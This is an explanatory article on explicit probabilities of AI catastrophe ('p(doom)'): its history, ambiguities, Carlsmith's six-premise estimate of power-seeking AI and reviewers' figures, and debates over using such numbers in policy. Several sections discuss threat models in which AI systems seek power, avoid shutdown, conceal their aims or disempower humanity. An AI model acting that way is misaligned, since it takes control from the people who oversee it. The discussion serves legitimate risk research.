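# How researchers and policymakers have received explicit probabilities of AI catastrophe

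## What a subjective probability is and how such numbers entered AI risk writing

An explicit probability of AI catastrophe is a number, such as 5% or 10%, that someone gives to express how strongly they believe artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. It is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". AI researchers, philosophers, company executives and journalists have all offered one, usually because they want to make a vague worry comparable between people. Critics doubt that anybody knows enough to justify a figure, and the columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, described the practice as making up a number.

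A subjective probability, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. For example, a traveller on a late train might think there is a 70% chance of making the connection. There are no identical journeys from which to calculate a frequency, but the 70% still has a definite meaning, which the traveller's choice between two bets shows. One bet wins a prize if the traveller makes the connection, and the other wins the same prize if the traveller draws a red ball at random from an urn of 100 balls. If the traveller prefers the train bet when 60 balls are red, prefers the urn bet when 80 are red, and has no preference when 70 are red, the credence is 0.7.

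A car accident rate, by contrast, is a frequency. If 50 of an insurer's 1,000 policyholders had an accident last year, the rate is 5%, and anyone who counts the same files will get the same answer. Two passengers on the train can hold different credences without either making an error, because one may have heard an announcement that the other missed. People often base credences on frequencies. A driver might start from the insurer's 5% and adjust it because she drives mostly at night. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to start from, so *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats p(doom) as a subjective probability and notes that no standard method exists for calculating it.

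Credences can still be checked when there are enough of them. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone is a weak test. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

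Forecasters therefore also use scoring rules, which are formulas for grading a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If the traveller says 0.7, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if they make the connection and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they miss it. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

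Forecasters also get their best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is q but announces p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. The other common rule, the logarithmic score, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who assigned 0% to an event that then occurs.

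Neither rule is much use for judging forecasts of human extinction. If the century passes safely, a person who said 10% scores 0.01 and a person who said 1% scores 0.0001. But a safe century was 90% likely on the first view and 99% likely on the second, so the outcome is only weak evidence for one over the other. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. One reader, commenting under *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, argued that there are too few events to test the philosopher Toby Ord's calibration on, so the best anyone could do is test it on other questions and hope that the skill carries over.

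### How the numbers spread

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He suggested attention-seeking as one reason, since the astronomer Martin Rees had attracted notice by giving a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. Tyler used "doom" to mean the end of the world from any cause.

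Numerical estimates of AI risk were already circulating by then. An informal 2008 survey, mentioned in the discussion under *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, had collected estimates of the chance of extinction before 2100 from causes including AI. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was asked about extinction within a year of human-level AI. He answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, reprints the exchange. In 2017, the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated a 1% to 10% risk of a "severe, even existential catastrophe" from machine intelligence within 100 years.

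Ord's book *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, included a table estimating the chance that various threats would cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. The estimates were 1 in 10 for "unaligned artificial intelligence", 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord put the total risk from all sources at 1 in 6. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, irreversible collapse or irreversible dystopia.

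To reach the 1 in 10, he started from what he took to be the general view of experts, that there was about a 1 in 2 chance that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task would be developed within the century. A total of 1 in 10 then implies a risk of roughly 1 in 5 if such agents arrive.

Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%. The forum writer MichaelA, who wrote the *Some thoughts* post, found even that range surprisingly confident for such a subject. Ord's defence was that small differences in evidence can produce wide differences in these numbers. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% would move to roughly 10% after seeing evidence eleven times more likely in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that is not. Four years later, in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord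 gave no new figures. He said that none of the original ones had moved far and that the changes in AI pointed in no clear direction.

The next major estimate came from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which calculated the probability of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps. Readers debated the report on the forum page *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Its readers were still mostly people who already worried about AI.

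That changed after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Within two weeks, the blog Astral Codex Ten (2023) listed named estimates from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to above 90% for Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, began warning of catastrophe that spring. By December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) was explaining the term to general readers as slang spreading quickly through the technology industry. The term reached a far larger public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger of the AI developer Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely calculate such odds.

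### What a stated p(doom) can mean

Two people who state a p(doom) may be talking about different events. Paul Christiano, who once led the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, tried to clear up confusion about his own views in April 2023 by answering several versions of the question separately. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces the full list:

- He put AI takeover at 22%. Of this, 15 points were for AI systems that humans build, and 7 for still smarter systems that those AIs build in turn.
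- He put the death of most humans within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war.
- He put the chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years at 46%. This adds to the 22% for takeover the 9% for deaths from other causes, and a further 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia.

Christiano's p(doom) on a single day was therefore 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the question. Even the 20% referred to the death of more than half of humanity, not strictly to extinction. He also asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. Retellings left out most of this detail. Business Insider reported only an earlier figure of 10% to 20% from a podcast.

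How a probability of doom can be used depends on which outcomes it covers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) starts by defining the outcome as extinction by AI. This lets him calculate that cutting the probability by 0.1% saves over eight million lives in expectation, since that is about 0.1% of the world's population. The same calculation would make no sense for a p(doom) that includes futures in which AI takes control and everyone lives. *Taboo p(doom)*, another LessWrong discussion, points out that two people can give the same number while one pictures humans "stripped for their atoms" and the other a slow loss of control in which nobody dies, and that preventing these outcomes might take different measures.

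A second source of confusion is that the estimates cover different periods. Ord's figure covers a century and Hubinger's a decade. Christiano's period starts only when powerful AI exists, and Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, gave 50% over "an undefined time period". A steady risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over ten years and nearly 10% over a hundred, so people with the same view of the danger could report figures that differ almost tenfold.

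People who repeat an estimate often change both the outcome and the period it covers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites Ord's 1 in 6 as the probability of "human extinction by 2100". Ord's figure was for existential catastrophe, a broader category, through about 2120.

Speakers also differ in what they assume. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 50% in October 2026 for the case in which someone builds superintelligence. This is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one thing assuming another is true, and it is compatible with a much lower overall figure. Assumptions about how people will respond matter as much. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that Ord's 10% already allows for serious work on safety. Without that work, his figure would presumably be higher. Christiano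 gave 15% for takeover by human-built AI, but about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single figures because they don't show whether a person who says 90% thinks the world can't prevent catastrophe or thinks it can but won't.

Hinton has given two honest estimates of existential risk, one before and one after weighing his colleagues' opinions. Answering questions at the AI evaluation group METR in June 2024, he said that he personally thought the risk was above 50%. He added that he did not usually say so, because others thought it lower, and that a figure taking account of everyone he knew would be 10% to 20%. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the first figure, while The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives only 10–20%, as a chance of extinction within three decades. Anyone who wants to pool expert opinion has reason to prefer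 the first figure, because the second already includes his colleagues' views and would count them twice.

With those cautions, the range of named estimates is very wide. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who regards the probability as effectively zero. Four of the most familiar positions are these:

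| Person | Date | Probability | Outcome meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity, which he called less likely than an asteroid doing so |
| Toby Ord | March 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years, allowing for expected safety work |
| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | Over 50% on his own view; 10–20% after weighing others' | "The existential threat", with no period attached |
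| Eliezer Yudkowsky | March 2023; 2025 | Above 90%; above 95% | Human extinction after losing control of superintelligent AI (2025 figure) |

Yudkowsky's row is the least reliable, since both figures are other people's summaries. The first comes from Astral Codex Ten, which wrote only that he "seems to think" it, and the second from *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which took it from an online list. In the same June 2024 session, Hinton attributed 99.999% to him, a figure that *If Anyone Builds It* rejects as "an insane degree of confidence".

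### The case for dropping the term

Some people who take the danger seriously would like others to stop using the term p(doom). Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) argued that the term does active harm, and gave its ambiguity as the first reason. It can refer to death within ten years, death within two centuries or death given superintelligence. People may disagree about each of these for different reasons, such as whether language models can reach human-level ability or whether a superintelligence is hard to control. One of King's readers described two people who both expect humanity to lose control of its future. One reports a p(doom) of 90%, the other reports 5% because they count only killing, and both wrongly conclude that they disagree about the facts.

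King also wrote that most people find explicit probabilities strange, and that attaching them to a claim that already sounds strange invites listeners to dismiss both. Campaigners on climate change and nuclear war had mostly kept their probabilities for academic settings. He also thought that giving a high p(doom) had become a sign of loyalty to the group and gave opponents an easy target. He advised naming the exact event when talking to people at ease with probability, and using ordinary words such as "risky" with everyone else.

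The first of these arguments is by far the best supported, as the retellings of Christiano, Hinton and Ord show. But it is an argument against using an undefined word, not against well-specified probabilities. King had little evidence for his claims about persuasion beyond his own arguments on Twitter, and he labelled the post "complete speculation". One reader replied that plain talk of risk only invites the answer that all technologies are risky and we are still here, and saw no way to counter that answer without probabilities. The same reader thought that believing in a substantial chance of extinction marks a person as an outsider far more than the vocabulary does.

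Yudkowsky has also advised against using the term "p(doom)". In the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a commenter who works on preventing AI takeover agreed that the term blurs takeover, extinction and the loss of all value. But they wanted to keep the numbers, and described constantly estimating the risk under particular conditions, such as whether AI systems turn out to scheme against their developers and whether a responsible company has a three-year lead.

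## Written reviews of Joe Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate

Unlike most people who state a p(doom), Joe Carlsmith showed how he reached his, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). A dozen reviewers then put their own numbers on each step of his argument, which makes the report the best-documented test of whether probabilities help people find out what they disagree about. His stated purpose was less to arrive at any specific number than to lay out the arguments so that others could debate them productively.

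His argument covers one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems with faulty objectives seek power over people and get it. It has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. **Timelines (65%).** It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people.
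2. **Incentives (80%).** There are strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some systems in use do seek power in such ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. **Disempowerment (40%).** This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
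6. **Catastrophe (95%).** That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Every figure after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises. The 40% for disempowerment, for instance, is the probability given that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith kept it well below certainty because that much damage, equal to only about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of ending human control. Multiplying the six figures gives the chance that all the premises hold: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

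Carlsmith had limited confidence in this result. When he replaced his figures with low and high alternatives, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regarded the 5% as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two, because AI systems could seize power even if some premises were false.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, without giving a reason or new figures for the premises. In a reply to one of the reviewers, Nate Soares, he wrote that he had been thinking about raising the disempowerment figure, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from AI may be closer to losing control altogether than he had assumed. Doubling only that figure, to 80%, would raise the product to just over 10%. This may be why he changed his estimate, but that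 is a guess.

### Where the reviewers differed

Carlsmith's employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review a draft and rate the premises. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects twelve of these reviews. In 2023 he added ratings from 21 superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions.

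The table shows estimates from eight of the reviewers, with Carlsmith's and the superforecasters' median for comparison, all as percentages. "Product" is the row's step estimates multiplied together, and "Overall" is the overall estimate the reviewer gave.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
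| Nate Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 | Over 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | None given | 2 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |
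| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

Soares's total is more than three million times Thorstad's. Readers could learn little about the reasons for this gap from the totals alone, and in some cases the totals would mislead them. Wallace, a philosopher, gave a total of 2%, lower than Carlsmith's 5%, because he thought there was only a 10% chance that the necessary AI systems would be possible by 2070. If they are possible, his other figures imply a 17% chance that humanity loses power, about twice Carlsmith's 8%. News that such systems were on the way should therefore raise Wallace's estimate much more than Carlsmith's.

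Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel gave almost the same overall probability for different reasons. Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. He disagreed mainly about timelines and what happens after a failure. He expected people to correct most failures with help from other AI systems, and thought the AI systems they failed to correct might have values only subtly different from ours, or even better ones. Garfinkel's lowest figure was for alignment difficulty. He thought it plausible that developers could fairly easily select for systems that don't seek power.

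The superforecasters' ratings are the most informative. Their figures for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, double Carlsmith's 21%. Their figures for the other three premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought it likelier than he did that the world would face a hard technical problem, but about fifty times less likely that the problem would then end in existential catastrophe. Arguments about whether people would contain dangerous AI systems in time are therefore the most likely to change their minds, or Carlsmith's.

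Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how well their skill at short-run questions would apply to a question about 2070, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He did become somewhat more sceptical of his own view. Experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a larger exercise, had also kept to their estimates after arguing with superforecasters.

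Breaking the estimate into steps often showed where people disagreed. One reader of the collected reviews praised the format for making it easy to see the cruxes, the questions whose answers would bring two people who disagree closer together. The format worked less well for Carlsmith and Soares, who differed on every premise and had no single crux. Carlsmith's best guess was that he leaned slightly optimistic on many things at once, including how fast AI would improve and how competently governments would respond.

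The reviewers may also not always have been rating the same thing. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel wrote that he did not have a clear idea of what the "permanent disempowerment" of humanity meant. Killing or imprisoning everyone would clearly qualify, but he was unsure about a world run by digital copies of human minds, and Carlsmith agreed that some versions of that world were edge cases. Carlsmith gave less weight to the superforecasters' 40% on the catastrophe premise because he thought the premise was largely a question of ethics, which forecasting skill does little to answer.

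### Whether multiplying steps makes the answer too low

The most common objection to Carlsmith's method predates his report. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1 in 64, or about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

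Yudkowsky used this example to describe what he called the Multiple-Stage Fallacy, which involves three errors. First, people don't account for how much they would have learned by the time they reach a late stage. For example, a candidate who has won four contests is stronger than he looked at the start. Second, people overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so listing enough stages can make any outcome look unlikely.

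Not everyone accepted that this was a fallacy. Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. Another commenter, who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project, recalled that the top forecasters there multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time.

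Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He pointed out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, so an estimate with n steps tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for the six premises in Carlsmith's main argument and 12.5% for a three-premise version in his appendix. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

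Carlsmith had written the three-premise version to guard against this. It also gives about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). But the agreement is weak evidence, because he had deliberately kept his figures consistent across the versions and was used to thinking in six steps.

The reviewers' numbers are better evidence that splitting the argument into steps affects the estimate. Soares got 77% from three premises and 69% from six. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Garfinkel later wrote that his 0.4% had surprised him, and that he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their direct estimate. Part of that gap may arise because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' individual products.

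All of these people gave a higher probability when they judged the claim as a whole than when they multiplied the probabilities of its parts. This doesn't show which estimate was better. Psychologists have found that people can rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith similarly argued in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that leaving a claim whole can hide how many separate things have to happen.

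He and Soares also disagreed about whether to multiply the probabilities of the conditions for catastrophe or of those for survival. A reader in the same forum discussion had complained that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that there won't be one. Soares responded with a calculation in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would get a 22.5% chance of survival, so multiplying cautious-looking estimates would now produce a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

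Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly need all three. People might get lucky with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Other claims really are conjunctions, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack, and for those it is right to multiply the probabilities. In his view, AI catastrophe requires at least two or three separate things to happen, so a three-step argument isn't artificially long.

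Correlation between the steps is the harder problem for Carlsmith, and a made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. If they are incompetent, the chance of high-impact failures is 90%, and the chance of disempowerment after such failures is 70%. If they are competent, the chances are 40% and 10%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures, and they multiply to 26%. But the true chance of both is half of 0.90 × 0.70 plus half of 0.40 × 0.10, or 33.5%. A trillion dollars of damage from high-impact failures would be evidence that governments were incompetent, so the chance of disempowerment at that point is about 52%, not 40%.

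With this correction, Carlsmith's total would rise from 5% to between 6% and 7%. Stronger correlations across more of the premises would raise it further, but only an enormous effect would bring it to Soares's 77%. Soares still got 69% when he multiplied his probabilities for all six premises, and he wrote that the gap between 5% and 77% was too stark to come from method alone. The two men mostly disagreed about AI and about how well people would respond to it.

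### Thorstad's challenge to the premises

Thorstad, a philosopher, objects to the reasoning behind Carlsmith's figures. In his review, he gave alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1% and asked for a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examines the existing arguments for that claim and finds none of them strong enough. Garfinkel had also found the case for power-seeking the least convincing part of the report.

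The usual argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI system whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to win at chess would both do better with more money and computers, and with nobody able to switch them off. Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but argues that it doesn't follow that an agent will pursue it, because most agents care about several things. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Carlsmith's conclusion needs an even stronger claim, that many AI systems would pursue power so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded.

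Thorstad considers two ways to support this. One relies on examples of AI systems that learned the wrong goal. For instance, an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that these cases involve very simple systems, and that modern language models understand what people want. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

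The other support is a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved that, in a simple model of decision-making, an agent does best under most ways of assigning values to outcomes by keeping its options open, and so avoids being shut down. Thorstad objects that we can learn little about the values an agent will have after training by counting possible values. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

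He also proposes replacing the single "off" state in the model with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same counting argument, most agents would then choose to count sheep. Either this is right and the danger is easy to remove, or it seems absurd and the counting argument is a poor guide to what agents do.

The sheep example is effective against the theorem. The GPT-4o example is much weaker, because a model can know what people consider right without being motivated by it. Carlsmith had already made this point, arguing that a system programmed to lose at chess won't try to win, or to reduce poverty, just because it becomes more intelligent and understands what people mean by "good". Thorstad acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

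Thorstad's paper also does not establish his figure of 0.1%. He argues that nobody has shown that AI systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale, but there could still be a substantial chance that they would. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty was always a judgement made without proof. The criticism concerns analytic confidence, meaning how well founded a probability is rather than how high it is. Someone could accept everything in Thorstad's paper and keep the 40%, while admitting that it rests on very little.

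### Bates's reanalysis and the choice of average

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, reached a lower figure than Carlsmith's by combining the steps differently. In an essay for a 2022 prize contest, Bates kept the structure of Carlsmith's argument but collected new estimates from 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates asked them about an out-of-control AI at any date, with no 2070 deadline. Ordinary ways of averaging the answers gave a risk between 10% and 50%.

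Bates instead treated the spread of answers at each step as uncertainty about that step's true probability. The method, which Ord helped develop for a different problem, draws a possible value for each step, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible risks. Bates's best estimate from this range was 1.6%, and more than half of the results were below 3%.

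A simple example shows why the answer falls so far. Suppose a catastrophe needs two independent steps, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 1% or 99%. There are three possible results:

| True probabilities of the two steps | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1% | 25% | 0.01% |
| One 1%, the other 99% | 50% | 0.99% |
| Both 99% | 25% | 98.01% |

The mean risk is 25%, but the median is about 1%. A low probability at any one step makes the whole product low, so most of the possible worlds are fairly safe, and a minority of very dangerous ones raise the mean. Adding more steps strengthens this effect.

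Both averages are correct, but they are suited to different purposes. Someone betting on the catastrophe in this example or calculating expected deaths should use the mean, 25%, because the median would badly understate the danger.

Bates argued that the mean is of little help to a funder choosing what to do, and that a funder who knows the risk is probably either tiny or enormous should pay for research to find out which. Bates thought the best question to research was whether people could stop an AI that had already acquired significant resources. Survey respondents who called themselves experts thought there was about a 3 in 4 chance that people would fail, while the others gave roughly even odds, and this accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups. Carlsmith and the superforecasters were divided over a similar question.

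The choice of average matters just as much for the twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' overall estimates have a mean of about 17%, a median of about 3%, and a geometric mean (the twelfth root of the twelve figures multiplied together) of about 1%. Leaving out Thorstad's estimate alone would raise the geometric mean to nearly 3%, because it is very sensitive to tiny numbers. The ordinary mean is sensitive to large numbers and would fall to 11% without Soares's estimate.

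Bates's result also depends on drawing the probability of each step independently. The reviewers' figures suggest that these probabilities are correlated. Soares and Kokotajlo were well above Carlsmith on nearly every premise, perhaps because a few underlying beliefs about AI affect all of their answers. If the two steps in the example always had the same true probability, either both 1% or both 99%, the mean risk would be 49% instead of 25%, and the chance of living in the dangerous world would be 50%.

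## Arguments over whether these probabilities can justify policy

Carlsmith's reviewers gave very different probabilities, but by 2024 people were citing such estimates in debates about legislation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that governments should not act on them.

They had no objection to academic forecasting of AI risk, and thought that forecasts might help companies and other private decision-makers. Gowers, for instance, used his estimate of the lives that a 0.1% cut in risk would save to explain his private decision to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He didn't know how worried he ought to be, but if he is wrong, he has mostly wasted his own time.

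A government that restricts AI burdens people who may not share its beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of limiting open models, whose weights anyone can download. Companies and researchers who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative future danger. They argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The government therefore owes the people it restricts an explanation of the probability it relied on, and only the forecaster can supply one. They consider whether a forecaster could base that explanation on past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement.

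### Past cases and theories

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone estimates a probability, such as an insurer's accident records. Choosing one always takes some judgement, because the insurer could use everybody in the same city or only people of the same age with the same type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that for car accidents the choice might change the answer by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has noted that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, but that forecasters could also have treated it as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement.

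People have tried to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe from animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. Two years later, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, added that no field has a track record of predicting such an event.

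Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks people have some basis for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe. His post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) points out that most technologies don't destroy the world, which is a reason to start from a low probability. But AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so counting past inventions won't settle the probability. Governments face a similar difficulty when they have to judge the risk of nuclear escalation, because only one war has involved nuclear weapons.

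Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the uniqueness of AI risk is a matter of degree, so they can't hold that history is irrelevant. Their stronger point is that people who rely on history don't arrive at similar probabilities. Those who compare AI to earlier inventions will start from a tiny probability, while those who compare it to the arrival of a more capable species will start from a large one, and neither group has an argument that would oblige the other to switch.

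A good theory can support a probability estimate for an event that has no recorded cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extend that relationship to larger asteroids. Data from nuclear weapons tests also help them estimate how much dust would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the resulting probabilities because the system is purely physical. The closest equivalents for AI are forecasts that estimate when human-level systems will arrive by assuming that they need about as much computation as a brain. Even if that assumption is right, it doesn't help predict whether people will keep control.

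One reader of their essay noticed another difference. An asteroid estimate can leave out human action, which gives a baseline for judging a deflection plan. An AI estimate that leaves out human action would be zero, since people have to build the AI. There is also no obvious baseline "without safety work", because companies try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. A legislator needs to know how much a particular law would change the risk, and a single p(doom) doesn't show that.

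### Probabilities as opinions

Narayanan and Kapoor write that a forecaster without past cases or a theory can only guess, and they call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, high estimates from AI experts were at least a hundred times the low estimates from superforecasters, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the written explanations were the same kind of speculation anybody might offer about superintelligence. They also worry that people trust a number more than a verbal judgement because numbers usually come from a method. Shendruk (2026) similarly complains in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a 10% estimate sounds scientific and gives authority to an otherwise wild claim.

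Alexander replies that a percentage is mainly a clearer way of stating an opinion. If a space agency's experts call a crewed Mars landing before 2050 "unlikely", the agency might want to act differently depending on whether they mean 5% or 25%, and "unlikely" could mean either. Alexander thinks a report that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% has the same status as "climatologists believe global warming is real". It doesn't replace Bengio's arguments, which anyone can look up.

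The comparison with climatologists helps him less than the Mars example. Climatologists' work includes the measurements and models that produce their conclusions, whereas Bengio's work gives reasons for concern but no calculation that leads to 20% rather than 2%.

People who state probabilities for both AI catastrophe and an earlier event do, though, commit themselves to a limit on how far that event could raise their estimate of catastrophe. A sceptic might put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%, while a worried colleague puts them at 10% and 80%. If the attack happened, the sceptic's estimate could rise up to a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, but the colleague's could rise only to 12.5%, because the colleague already largely expected the attack. Comparing their numbers therefore shows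 which events would bring the two closer together.

One defender of forecasting answered Narayanan and Kapoor by pointing to the invasion of Ukraine. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides of the question. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of a forecast adding to what words could convey, but the forecasters had fresh evidence every week and learned the outcome within three months.

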